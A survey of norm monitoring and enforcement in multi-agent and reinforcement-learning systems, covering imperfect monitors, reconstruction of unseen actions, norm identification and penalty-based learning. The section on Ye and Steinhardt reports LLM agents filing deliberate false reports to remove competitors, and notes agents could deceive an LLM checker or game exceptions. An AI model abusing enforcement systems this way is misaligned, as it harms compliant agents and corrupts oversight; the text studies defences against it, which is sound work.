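The form of a norm affects when this procedure detects a violation. In one example, a car on a ring road may not exceed 60 mph between positions 1 and 3. If the norm prohibits going faster than that at position 2, a car travelling at 70 mph violates it there. If the norm requires the car to pass position 2 at 60 mph before reaching position 3, the program detects the violation only at position 3.

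### A camera that cannot distinguish 60 from 70

The procedure requires a monitor that can establish whether the norm's condition holds, whether the required or forbidden thing has happened, and whether the deadline has passed. Suppose the only possible speeds are 60, 70 and 80 mph, and the camera at position 2 shows only whether a car is going faster than 70. The monitor can establish that a car at 80 violated the 60 mph limit. The camera gives the same reading for a car at 60 as for one at 70, so the monitor returns "undefined" for both.

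Alechina and colleagues call a monitor imperfect for a norm if there is any case in which it cannot determine whether the norm was violated. A speed camera that is imperfect for one speed limit may be perfect for a limit of 70 mph. A road authority with an imperfect camera can buy a better one or replace the norm with the closest one that its camera can check.

Any behavior that violates the replacement norm must also violate the original, so that nobody is punished for obeying the original. Among the norms that meet this requirement, the best one misses the fewest violations of the original. The method for finding this norm first groups the situations that the monitor cannot distinguish. At position 2, cars at 60 or 70 mph form one group and cars at 80 mph form another.

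- For a prohibition, the new norm forbids a group only if the original forbids everything in it. This leaves a ban on driving at 80.
- For an obligation, the new norm accepts a group if anything in it satisfies the original. Driving at either 60 or 70 now counts as compliance. (The paper's example gives the group for 80 here, apparently by mistake.)

The method applies the same caution to conditions and deadlines. A norm takes effect only when the monitor can establish that its condition holds. An obligation expires only when the monitor can establish that the deadline has passed, whereas a prohibition expires as soon as the deadline may have passed.

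If 80 cars pass at 60 mph, 15 at 70 and 5 at 80, the monitor detects 5 of the 20 speeding cars under the new norm and wrongly flags none. A monitor that flagged every car that might be speeding would detect all 20, but it would also flag the 80 cars that obeyed the limit.

Finding the best replacement can take a long time. A monitor that can run 30 yes-or-no tests on a situation may have to distinguish more than a billion groups. Alechina and colleagues show that the problem itself is hard, so even a faster method would probably still take exponential time in the worst case. However, the designer can do the calculation before the system starts.

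Alechina and colleagues argue that norm-aware agents need to know which norms are actually in force to decide rationally whether to comply. But telling them can undermine the original norm. For example, an agent that cares only about sanctions will drive at 70 once it learns what the camera can detect.

A replacement can also lose much of the original's purpose. Alechina and colleagues mention a university that requires lecturers to return feedback by a deadline. A program would struggle to judge whether the feedback is proper, but it can check that a message contains a grade and a minimum amount of text. Any lecturer who sends no such message has clearly broken the rule, but a lecturer can pass the check by padding a message with empty phrases.

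### Reconstructing unseen actions

In *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, Criado and Such (2015) infer what happened off camera without changing the norm or the cameras. In their example, three robots serve six offices, labelled a to f, and no robot may move into an office that another occupies. Cameras cover only the corridors between a and b, b and c, and b and f.

Robot 1 starts in office a, robot 2 in d and robot 3 in e, and all three move at once. A camera records robot 1 moving from a to b, which was empty. The other two robots are off camera, so a monitor that considers only observed actions finds no violation. In the next round, a camera records robot 3 moving from a to b. The monitor can now draw two conclusions about the first round.

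- Robot 3 started in e and ended in a, so it must have moved from e to a. Robot 1 was in a when the move began, so robot 3 violated the norm.
- Robot 2 started in d, where the corridors lead only to a and e. Both offices were occupied, so robot 2 violated the norm whichever one it entered.

Criado and Such call the first an identified violation, because the monitor can identify which action broke the norm, and the second a discovered violation, because the monitor can establish only that some action did. Robot 3 could have gone to f, which was empty. Robot 2 had no legal move, and the model does not allow it to stay in place, so punishing it could not teach it to choose better. Criado and Such reply that their aim is to detect violations, not to determine who is responsible, and that cases like this can reveal badly designed norms.

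Criado and Such offer two versions of the method. Full reconstruction lists every combination of unseen actions that fits the evidence and accepts only the actions common to all combinations. The number of combinations grows exponentially, so this is practical only in small systems. Approximate reconstruction considers each robot's possible actions separately, which takes far less time. They tested it in simulated buildings with up to 500 offices and 250 robots. The table shows the share of violations detected, counting both identified and discovered ones.

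| Corridors with cameras | Observed actions only | Approximate reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 23% |
| 40% | 31% | 52% |
| 60% | 55% | 81% |
| 80% | 78% | 95% |

Criado and Such require reconstruction to be sound but do not guarantee that it is complete. Soundness depends on their assumptions that the monitor has a complete list of the actions the robots can take and that nothing else moves the robots. If a technician carried robot 3 from e to a, the monitor would wrongly report that the robot had made the move itself. The detection rates were measured on robots that chose their moves at random. Robots that deliberately avoided the cameras would leave less evidence.

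### When half the flags are wrong

Real monitors make errors, and the damage these errors cause depends on how common violations are. Suppose agents perform 1,000 acts, of which 5% are violations. The monitor detects 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of the compliant acts.

- There are 50 violations, and the monitor flags 45 of them.
- There are 950 compliant acts, and the monitor flags 47.5 of them on average, or about 48.

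Slightly more than half of the flags are therefore false, even though the monitor flags only 5% of compliant acts. If half of the acts were violations, the same monitor would produce 450 correct flags and 25 wrong ones, so about 95% of its flags would be correct.

An organisation can reduce false accusations by checking each flag again before it imposes a sanction. If a second monitor has the same error rates as the first, and its errors are independent, it will confirm 40 or 41 of the 45 correct flags and only two or three of the wrong ones. But independence is hard to achieve, because if one monitor wrongly flags an unusual but legal act, another of similar design may well do the same.

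### False reports against competitors

When agents report one another, some false accusations may be deliberate. Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested this in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, using agents built on large language models. The agents competed in three simulated settings, each with its own norms.

- In the marketing setting, each agent advertises a product on social media. In every round, 64 simulated users can each vote for one post, and an agent's reward is its number of votes. The norms come from Meta's advertising standards and forbid deceptive claims, among other things.
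- In the chatbot setting, pairs of agents answer the same request, and five simulated users choose the better answer. The norms come from OpenAI's policies.
- In the fishing setting, agents share a lake that holds up to 3,000 fish, and each can catch up to 100 per round. The fish reproduce, but the fishery closes for everyone if fewer than 100 remain after a harvest. The norms come from a United Nations code for responsible fishing.

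Half of the agents in each simulation were good and half were bad. Ye and Steinhardt made some of the bad agents by fine-tuning a model on bad advice and insecure code, which had nothing to do with advertising, fishing or reporting. They made others with prompts at three levels. The first told the agent to win at all costs, the second hinted that it could use the enforcement system to remove competitors, and the third explicitly told it to use reports to remove them.

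The simulations lasted up to 15 rounds. Any agent could report another for violating a norm, and in the first version of the system, a single report removed the accused agent. A removed agent earned nothing for the rest of the simulation.

The fine-tuned bad agents violated the norms more often than the good ones, and in the marketing and chatbot settings they also filed many more false reports. As a result, the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. One bad agent reasoned that it should report Agent 58 because their products competed.

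In the fishing setting, the fine-tuned agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that this was also self-interest, because a fishing agent gains most from removing agents that take too many fish, while an advertiser can benefit from removing any competitor. Agents prompted to win at all costs made false reports that removed most of the fishing agents within three rounds.

One hope behind peer monitoring is that agents will report violations because violations harm them. In these results, the fine-tuned agents did so only when the violation damaged something they shared.

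### Making false reports costly

Ye and Steinhardt then tried four ways of handling reports. The first, Checked, has a small language model read the accused agent's recent actions and the reason for the report, and removes the agent only if the model finds a clear violation. An agent isn't penalized when its false report fails, so it can file another in the next round.

Backfire removes the reporter if the check rejects its report. This deters false reports but punishes an honest mistake as severely as a lie. It also punishes an accurate reporter if the small model wrongly clears the accused.

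RepVote gives each agent a reliability score based on its record:

reliability = (2 + valid reports) / (3 + valid reports + invalid reports)

A new agent's reliability therefore starts at 2/3. When it reports another agent, the system adds the reporter's reliability to the accused agent's suspicion score. Once that score reaches 2/3, the system checks the accused, updates the reliability of every agent that contributed to the score, and resets the score. A single report from a new agent can therefore trigger a check. After one invalid report, the agent's reliability is 2/4, so its next report cannot trigger a check by itself.

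An agent can exploit RepVote by mixing true reports with false ones. If half its reports are valid, its reliability settles near 0.5 no matter how many false reports it files. EscRepVote prevents this by penalizing each invalid report more than the last. The first counts as k invalid reports, the second as 2k, the third as 3k, and so on. The table shows the reliability of an agent that files equal numbers of valid and invalid reports when k is 3. It also includes a version with a fixed penalty for comparison.

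| Valid and invalid reports | RepVote | Fixed penalty of 3 | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of each | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 4 of each | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 10 of each | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

With the fixed penalty, reliability levels off at 0.25, but with escalating penalties it keeps falling towards zero. The same formula eventually silences honest agents too. An agent that reports correctly 95% of the time would have a reliability of 0.68 after 100 reports but only 0.20 after 1,000. A system that ran for longer than these simulations would need some way to discount old mistakes.

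### How well the mechanisms worked

To compare the mechanisms, Ye and Steinhardt tracked the share of violators and the share of compliant agents that each one removed as a simulation went on. They combined these into a score, where random removal gets 1. A score of 2 means that the mechanism removed twice as large a share of violators as of compliant agents, on average over the range measured. The table gives the scores for fine-tuned bad agents and for those explicitly told to abuse the reports. "Naive" is the original system, in which one report is enough to remove an agent.

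| Mechanism | Marketing, fine-tuned | Chatbot, fine-tuned | Fishing, fine-tuned | Marketing, told to abuse | Chatbot, told to abuse | Fishing, told to abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
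| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

Backfire did best when bad agents lied constantly, because each lie gave the system a chance to remove the liar. But when the bad agents were fine-tuned chatbots, it did worse than random removal. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent, including those not shown here. In eight of them, it also used less computation for checks than Checked did.

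An operator that doesn't know what kind of bad agents to expect therefore has reason to choose EscRepVote, as Ye and Steinhardt recommend. But EscRepVote never removes an agent for making false reports. A liar loses its influence but stays in the market until other agents' reports about its conduct lead to its removal. A correct check would not remove an agent that advertised honestly and lied only in its reports.

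### The limits of a model as judge

All these scores depend on knowing which agents actually violated the norms. Ye and Steinhardt used a language model, GPT-5 mini, to judge this from records of the simulations. This judge was separate from the small model that checked reports, and it had access to the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions. An agent counted as a violator if the judge found a clear violation in any round.

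To test this judge, Ye and Steinhardt compared its decisions with those of a stronger model, GPT-5.4. When the judge called an agent a violator, the stronger model agreed in 88% to 97% of cases, depending on the setting. But the judge found only 76% to 80% of the violators that the stronger model found, so they regard their violation rates as conservative. The missed violators may also have inflated the count of false reports, since a report counted as false if the judge had not flagged the accused agent.

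Agreement between two language models doesn't show that a person would agree with either. The figures also look better because violations were common. In the chatbot setting, the stronger model classed 548 of 887 agents as violators, and the judge flagged 438 of them. The judge also flagged 60 of the 339 agents that the stronger model classed as compliant, a false alarm rate of about 18%. If 5% of 1,000 agents were violators, the same error rates would produce about 40 correct flags and 168 wrong ones.

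A bad agent could also try to deceive the model that checks reports, for example by wording a misleading advertisement so that a small model finds nothing wrong. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that their experiments do not cover attacks on the checker. EscRepVote would be especially vulnerable because it would lower the reliability of the agents that had correctly reported the advertisement.

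## Working out which norms are in force

Sanctions can guide an agent only if it knows the norms, and in most of the architectures described so far, the agent is given them. Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, note that many systems are built on the assumption that the norms never change or that newcomers learn them on arrival. When these assumptions fail, an agent has to infer from behaviour and sanctions which norms are in force, a task called norm identification.

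For ordinary reasons, agents can fail to work out which norms are in force. In *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues mention unwritten or changing norms, agents without a shared vocabulary, and agents that deliberately mislead newcomers.

### Habits and norms

Common behaviour is weak evidence of a norm because people often have other reasons to do the same thing. If a newcomer to a park sees forty people walk round a lawn and nobody cross it, there may be a ban on crossing, or the grass may be wet. Cranefield and colleagues describe an earlier project, EMIL, in which an agent could infer a norm because one behaviour was more common than another in the same context. An agent using that test would infer a norm even if people were only avoiding wet grass.

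If a newcomer sees a bystander shout at someone who crosses the lawn, that is better evidence of a norm than seeing people avoid the lawn, because wet grass could explain the avoidance but not the shouting. It still isn't proof, since the bystander may have a private grudge.

In 2011 Hollander and Wu combined the research on norms into a life cycle. An authority or repeated interaction creates a potential norm, which spreads from agent to agent. Agents sanction those who deviate, and others accept the norm and eventually follow it without outside pressure. It becomes a norm of the society once enough agents do this. When agents no longer agree on it, the society forgets it and new norms take its place.

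Hollander and Wu put norm recognition in the enforcement stage, since an agent can't identify deviants without knowing the norm. A newcomer needs it earlier, while the norm is still spreading. Agents often learn norms by watching their neighbours, and an agent that misreads their behaviour may acquire a different norm. After recognising a norm, an agent decides separately whether to adopt it.

### Mining what comes before a sanction

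Savarimuthu and colleagues designed agents that infer norms from sanctions. These agents can recognise a sanction, such as yelling, but don't know what it is for. In a simulated restaurant, waiters yell at some of the customers who leave without tipping, and an observing agent has to work out why.

1. The observer records events and extracts the last few between each customer and waiter. One such episode might be order, eat, pay, depart, sanction.
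2. It separates the episodes that contain a sanction from those that don't.
3. It looks for sequences that the sanctioned episodes share. In the worked example, all of them include paying and then departing.
4. It searches the other episodes for the same sequence with something added. Of six unsanctioned episodes, two include paying and later departing, and in both the customer tips in between.
5. It treats tipping after paying as a candidate norm and asks a nearby agent whether the norm exists.

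Prohibitions are easier to identify than obligations. If people keep getting sanctioned after dropping litter, littering is probably prohibited. Obligations are harder to identify because people are sanctioned for failing to do something.

The agent needs the last step because the data can fit several norms. In the example, "tip after paying" and "tip after eating and paying" fit equally well. The neighbour might lie, so the agent could ask several neighbours, or leave without tipping and see what happens. But the method depends on violations, because if every customer tips, nobody yells and the agent has nothing to analyse.

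### Comparing candidate norms

Oren and Meneguzzi instead infer norms from compliant behaviour. Their observer works out which plans the other agents are following and looks for states they always reach or always avoid. In its simplest form, the method assumes that nobody breaks the norms.

Cranefield and colleagues combine evidence from observed routes and from sanctions. For each candidate norm, their agent tracks the odds that the norm exists rather than no norms at all. After each observation, it multiplies these odds by two ratios. One compares the probability of the observed route with and without the norm, and the other does the same for the presence or absence of a sanction.

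To calculate the ratios, the agent must know which plans the others could have chosen and make assumptions about the society. In the experiments, observers notice 99% of violations and sanction 99% of those they notice. Each step also carries a 1% chance of a punishment unrelated to norms. Every candidate norm starts at odds of 0.5, so it is half as probable as there being no norms.

Suppose the candidate norm is "nobody may cross the lawn", and two routes are equally attractive, one across the lawn and one round it. Suppose also that 70% of people comply with norms while the rest choose a route at random.

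- **Someone walks round, and nobody reacts.** With a ban, 85% of people would do this: the 70% who comply and half of the other 30%. Without one, 50% would. The agent multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.5, or 1.7, which raises them from 0.5 to 0.85. The lack of a sanction changes nothing, because there was no violation.
- **Someone crosses, and a bystander shouts.** With a ban, 15% of people would cross, compared with 50% without one, so the route multiplies the odds by 0.3. The shout has a probability of about 98% if there is a ban and 1% if there isn't, so it multiplies them by 98. The odds rise from 0.85 to about 25.

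The shouting incident is as strong evidence for the norm as six or seven people walking round the grass. If the grass is wet and 90% of people would have walked round it anyway, each person who does so multiplies the odds that the norm is in force by only about 1.08, and it takes about 45 of them to match the incident.

The method gives a strange result when compliance is very high. If 99% of people comply, the crossing multiplies the odds of a ban by 0.01, which cancels out the evidence from the shout. The agent then has two unlikely explanations, a violator or an unprovoked shout, and they are about equally probable. A person would probably conclude that there was a ban and that compliance was lower than they had thought, but this agent can't, because the compliance rate it assumes is fixed in advance.

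Some norms are also impossible to tell apart. With only two routes, a ban on crossing the lawn has the same effect as a duty to take the path. The difference would matter only if a third route opened.

Cranefield and colleagues compared the methods on simulated agents moving through a network of 35 points. The table gives the results after 20 observations, averaged over 50 runs. Precision is the share of the learner's plans that comply with the real norms. Recall is the share of plans complying with the real norms that the learner's inferred norms permit.

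| Chance that an agent disregards the norms | Bayesian precision | Bayesian recall | Event-mining precision | Event-mining recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65% | 96% | 45% | 5% |
| 30% | 67% | 85% | 5% | 1% |
| 60% | 62% | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| 100% | 57% | 74% | 0% | 0% |

Plan recognition alone scored zero on both measures in every row. Like event mining, it inferred norms so readily that they ruled out nearly everything the real norms allowed.

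The Bayesian learner still broke a norm in at least a third of its plans on average. In the first row, its precision was already 63% after one observation, and its recall rose from 43% to 96%, so further observations mostly helped it discard norms that didn't exist. The test also favoured this method because the simulated agents chose plans by the procedure the learner assumed. Cranefield and colleagues acknowledge that the real norms were also written in the method's own language.

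### A language model that must learn a hidden rule

These methods rely on a programmer to list the possible events or candidate norms. A language model might not need such a list. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reading the Room* with 48 arbitrary rules that are unlikely to have appeared in a model's training data. One rule requires a star symbol in every message, and another requires the invented word "drendal" in place of "and".

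In each test, two agents running GPT-5-nano know and follow the rule, but a newcomer running a small model, Gemma-3 4B, does not know it. The three debate 50 difficult multiple-choice questions for three rounds each. If the newcomer's latest message follows the rule, the others share their reasoning, which helps it answer correctly. Otherwise they reply "No response." The newcomer only watches at first, then takes part more and more often.

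A newcomer with just a memory of its last ten debates mostly failed to follow the rules, even when it ran on a version of Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model. Its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%. Wynn and colleagues then added a "normative module", in which a model rewrites the newcomer's message before the others see it. They tried four designs:

- Direct Edit receives sample conversations and makes the message consistent with them.
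- Infer + Edit first writes a description of the rule and then applies it.
- Contrastive also compares messages that followed the rule with messages that met a refusal.
- Theory of Mind keeps a record of what each agent seems to believe about the rule.

Direct Edit did best, with about 61% of messages following the rule. Results for Infer + Edit depended heavily on the model inside the module, ranging from 63% with Gemma 4 31B to 12% with GPT-5 Nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B. Rules that only required inserting a symbol or fixed phrase were the easiest, at 61%, while rules requiring an exact count averaged 17%. These averages are somewhat uncertain because the paper's figures don't always agree. For the rule requiring a check mark, the figure is 79% in the paper's analysis but about 55% in its table of individual norms.

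Wynn and colleagues conclude that language models need an explicit framework for normative reasoning to acquire norms, but their results support a narrower claim. The most successful module never states a rule, and its instructions don't mention norms. The newcomer with only a memory was told only to re-establish dialogue if the others wouldn't engage, with no hint that a hidden rule existed. The instructions for Infer + Edit and Contrastive, in contrast, explain that agents who break a rule get unhelpful replies. The newcomer may have failed because it never looked for a rule. Adding one sentence about the rule to its instructions, with the same memory, would have tested this.

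A second experiment gives stronger evidence that the models were imitating. Wynn and colleagues gave individual background agents habits that the group didn't enforce. Modules that followed the real rule better also copied more of these habits. In one case, the rule required a lightning symbol. The module's description correctly included it, but also listed a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish" as requirements. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules, which take sanctions into account, copied somewhat less.

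There was evidence available to separate the rule from the habits. If one agent uses stars and the other leaves them out without being refused, stars can't be compulsory. A Bayesian learner would sharply lower the odds of a rule requiring stars after each accepted message without them.

Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and gave the background agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet, so that imitating them would use up much of the limit. This didn't help either. Children copy fewer unnecessary actions in a comparable situation, but with Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model, both accuracy and rule-following fell by more than half.

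### Norms in stories and comic strips

Models do much better when they already know the norm. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) uses five familiar norms: knocking before entering, not littering, keeping one's place in a queue, being punctual and offering a seat to the elderly. Each norm has six stories. In five of them, someone either follows the norm, with or without praise, or breaks it and gets no reaction, gentle advice or a scolding. In the sixth, a bystander scolds the violator and also punishes others who failed to object, which involves a metanorm, a norm about how to respond to violations.

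GPT-4o wrote the 30 stories and turned each into a four-panel comic strip. Five models then answered eight questions about each version. Two asked what the norm was and whom it applied to, and the other six were yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone scolded the violator.

| Model | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.75% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 97.5% | 85.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 76.7% |
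| Average of all five models | 95.3% | 83.6% |

The other two models were Gemini 2.0 Flash and InternVL3. Metanorms were the hardest, with a median accuracy of 75%, compared with about 96% for ordinary violations and 91% for compliance.

The scores look less impressive next to a simple baseline. According to the paper's outline of the stories, "no" is the correct answer to 25 of every 36 yes-or-no questions. A model that identified the norm and its subject but answered "no" to everything else would score 77%, slightly more than Llama 4 Maverick scored on images. On the metanorm stories, it would score 62.5%.

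Two of the researchers set the correct answers, but outside evaluators checked the answers for two of the five norms and agreed with at least 95% of them. Chowdhury and colleagues redrew the six littering stories with another image generator to test whether GPT-4o had an advantage on its own pictures, and GPT-4o still came first. It may still have had an advantage from having written the stories.

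The test measures whether a model can apply a norm it probably learned in training, an ability that is useful for a monitor. It doesn't show that the model could discover an unfamiliar norm.

### A rule that everyone ignores

Suppose a sign forbids crossing the lawn, but everyone crosses and nobody objects. A new agent could adopt the written rule, treat crossing as allowed, or conclude that it ought to cross.

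Nothing the newcomer has seen supports the last option. Crossing is only a habit unless people disapprove of those who walk round. Such disapproval does occur elsewhere, as when drivers honk at someone who keeps to a speed limit that everyone else exceeds. If it occurred here, the newcomer would face two conflicting norms.

The choice between the other two depends on what the agent assumes about enforcement. Suppose that, after seeing the sign, it starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that the ban is in force. Under the same assumptions as before, each unpunished crossing multiplies the odds by about 0.006, so after two crossings they are about 28 to 1 against. If the agent instead assumes that only 5% of people comply and observers notice only 1% of violations, each unpunished crossing multiplies the odds by 0.94, and after 20 crossings they are almost 300 to 1 in favour.

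Hollander and Wu define a norm as a rule that most of the population considers valid. If everyone breaks a norm, that is evidence that it has lapsed but not proof, since many drivers who speed still think there should be a limit. In an institution, a rule normally stands until the authority that made it withdraws it, however many people ignore it.

The newcomer should therefore keep the written rule in its database, note that nobody seems to enforce it, and take the detour if it is short. If the detour is long, it should ask the park authority whether the rule still applies. A newcomer that simply copied the others would have no record of the ban if a warden started issuing fines.

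## Norms for agents whose behaviour is learned

The newcomer in the park can remember a rule that nobody enforces because its programmer gave it somewhere to store norms. An agent that learns by trial and error usually has no such store. In reinforcement learning, the agent looks for a policy, as agents based on Markov decision processes do, but by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. One common method, Q-learning, estimates the total future reward of each action in each situation. After training, the agent's program consists mainly of these estimates, and nobody could read a norm, such as the deadline for a review, from them.

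Alechina and colleagues' definition of a norm-aware agent is hard to apply to an agent whose behaviour is learned, because there is no reasoning about norms to inspect. One can still test such an agent by changing a norm after training and checking whether its behaviour changes. An N-2APL agent passes this test because it receives new obligations as data, while an agent that encountered the norm only as a lower reward during training fails until it is retrained.

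### Why a penalty is not a norm

The usual way to teach a learner a norm is to reduce its reward for each violation. Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), gives an example of the difficulty, in which a self-driving taxi has to collect a customer standing by a city road. The taxi may not stop on the road because there is a car park nearby, and the speed limit is 50 kph.

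| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive at 30 kph | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 kph | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 kph | 80 | 1 |

If the designer subtracts 30 for each violation, the value of stopping on the road falls from 100 to 70. Driving on at 50 kph is worth only 60, so the taxi still stops. Any penalty above 40 would make it drive on, but if stopping were worth 200, the penalty would have to exceed 140. Alcaraz points out that if rewards have no upper limit, the agent may always find one large enough to justify a violation. Multiplying the reward by zero after a violation doesn't work either, because it would raise a negative reward to zero and a second violation would add no further penalty.

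*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) avoids this by having the agent learn separate estimates of reward and violations. In one version, the agent first keeps the actions with the best violation estimate and then picks the one with the highest reward. The taxi would drive at 50 kph however much the customer was worth. The size of the penalty also stops mattering, because doubling it doubles every violation estimate and leaves their order unchanged. In another version, the agent multiplies the violation estimate by a weight and adds it to the reward estimate. The designer still has to make that weight large enough, although there is a method for calculating it.

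Deciding when to impose the penalty can be harder than choosing its size. In Neufeld's example, a car may not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe. To apply this rule, a program needs a definition of "safe" and a statement that turning right counts as proceeding. Neufeld therefore writes the norms in defeasible deontic logic and uses a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from rules, to check each action during training. The agent receives a penalty whenever the prover can derive that its action was forbidden.

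Even then, the penalty loses information in the norms. Neufeld shows this with an abstract contrary-to-duty case, which we can apply to the conference reviewer. At the deadline, the reviewer can send its review, warn the organisers that it will be late, or do nothing. It ought to send the review, and if it doesn't, it ought to warn them. Because it can do only one of these at a time, the duty to send the review implies a ban on the other two. These bans override the rule about warning, so the reviewer gets the same penalty for warning as for doing nothing. If it has no review to send and a warning takes some effort, it learns to do nothing.

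A designer could put the two actions in the right order by doubling the penalty for doing nothing. Neufeld suggests grading penalties by how much of the normative system an action violates, but leaves open whether an agent can learn such cases without further help from the theorem prover. The designer would also have to recalculate the grades whenever a norm changed, because the numbers don't contain the rules that produced them.

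### Filtering the learner's moves

*A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) puts the norms in a separate program that checks a trained agent's options before it moves. The agent plays Pac-Man, an arcade game in which a character eats food pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Ghosts normally kill Pac-Man, but after he eats a power pellet, he can eat them for 200 points each. The researchers forbade this in what they call the vegan version of the game. The ban lowers the highest possible score from 2,170 to 1,370, so the agent has a strong incentive to break it.

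Suppose Pac-Man is at position (2, 3) and a ghost that he could eat is just north of him, at (2, 4).

1. The agent sends the supervisor its situation and its possible moves, which are north, south, east, west and stop.
2. The supervisor translates the positions into logical facts. It treats a ghost as within reach of a move if the ghost is at most one cell from where that move would put Pac-Man.
3. Constitutive norms connect the ban to the moves. Moving north counts as eating the ghost, and so does stopping, because the ghost could step into Pac-Man's cell.
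4. The theorem prover derives a ban on both moves, and the supervisor removes them from the list.
5. The agent picks whichever of the remaining moves has the highest expected score.

If no legal move remains, the supervisor scores each move as the number of norms it complies with minus the number it violates. A move that violates one norm and complies with none gets −1, while a move that violates two gets −2, so the agent takes the first. Like ν-BDI's formula, this score gives every norm the same weight.

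The supervisor passes the outside test because the operator can edit the norms and the agent's behaviour changes at once, without retraining. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, present this as an advantage over penalties, along with a log of which norms the agent violated and when. In an easier version of the game, where only blue ghosts are off limits, the researchers used the log to find which extra norms they needed for full compliance. But only the supervisor is aware of the norms, and the learner just has fewer moves to choose from.

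### What Pac-Man lost by obeying

Neufeld's 2022 experiments compare the supervisor with training on violations. They use a smaller game on a 5 by 3 grid, with one ghost, one power pellet and 11 food pellets. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000. The two ways of combining reward and violations produced identical results, so they share a row in the table.

| What the agent learned from | Supervisor during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
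|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | No | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Reward and violations | No | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Reward only | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Reward and violations | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

Training on violations cut the number of ghosts eaten to a sixth but did not bring it near zero. The last row shows that Pac-Man could avoid almost all of these violations, so after 9,000 games the learner had probably not found the best possible policy, which is the one Neufeld's proofs cover.

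The supervisor stopped the reward-only agent from eating any ghosts, but the agent then lost most of its games. Neufeld compares this agent to a car whose usual route crosses private land. If the supervisor blocks the car only at the boundary, the car has to turn back, although a different route from the start would have been quicker. An agent that has also learned from violations can choose that route early. With the supervisor still there to block violations, this second agent won the most games and ate one ghost in 1,000 games, when it collided with the ghost at the moment it ate the power pellet.

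Alcaraz makes a related criticism of the supervisor. A filter that checks only the next move won't prevent a series of legal moves from leading to a position where every move is a violation. In that position, the agent's reward estimates don't indicate which violation would cause the fewest problems later.

Neufeld also tested whether the learner responds to the content of the norms. Pac-Man has a general duty to be benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person, which counts as not being benevolent. When Neufeld added an explicit permission to eat the blue ghost and retrained the agents, they behaved exactly like the agent that had learned from reward only, eating an average of 0.851 ghosts per game. A designer can therefore change what the agent learns by adding one norm, without adjusting any rewards.

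The approach doesn't depend on a particular theorem prover. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) describes a version of the supervisor written in answer set programming, a form of logic programming, and tests it on 1,000 games of Pac-Man.

### Violations that call for a repair

Other methods express restrictions in linear temporal logic, which can state conditions such as "always" and "eventually". One of them, shielding, uses a component built in advance to keep the learner out of unsafe states. This suits simple safety rules. But once an agent has broken a rule that something must always hold, the formula is false whatever the agent does next, so it gives the agent no reason to repair the violation. An AIhub article describes contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply when another obligation has been violated, as a problem for many basic methods of this kind.

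In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018) proposed a more flexible technique, named after a device that controls droids in *Star Wars*. The learner and the authority that restrains it may observe different features of the same world. A delivery robot might track its position and battery, while the authority tracks which doors are open. The authority states its requirements in temporal logic, and the learner adapts its goals to conform to them as far as possible.

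The original bolt rewards the agent for meeting the requirements, so when there are contrary-to-duty obligations, the agent can earn as much by violating a norm as by complying. A reviewer that earned one point for sending its review, or one point for warning the organisers that it hadn't, could do just as well by missing the deadline and sending the warning. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, instead have the agent minimise penalties for violations. A reviewer that missed the deadline would then have one violation if it warned the organisers and two if it didn't, while a punctual reviewer would have none. They report case studies in which their bolts handled contrary-to-duty obligations, exceptions and obligations that extend over time.

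### The Pinocchio pipeline

Alcaraz's thesis combines several of these ideas in a four-part architecture called π-NoCCHIO. The name joins π, the symbol for a policy, with Pinocchio, the puppet who does whatever brings a reward unless Jiminy Cricket advises him otherwise.

1. **Finding exceptions.** The designer supplies the norms, and an algorithm called ARIA looks for exceptions to them in records of behaviour.
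2. **Judging outcomes.** Each interested party, such as the taxi company or the police, has an "avatar", a set of rules that turns facts into arguments about whether a norm applies. A judge combines the arguments and decides whether the agent has committed a violation.
3. **Learning.** The agent learns separate estimates of reward and violations, as in Neufeld's work, and puts violations first.
4. **Preventing avoidance.** Further methods discourage the agent from gaming the exceptions.

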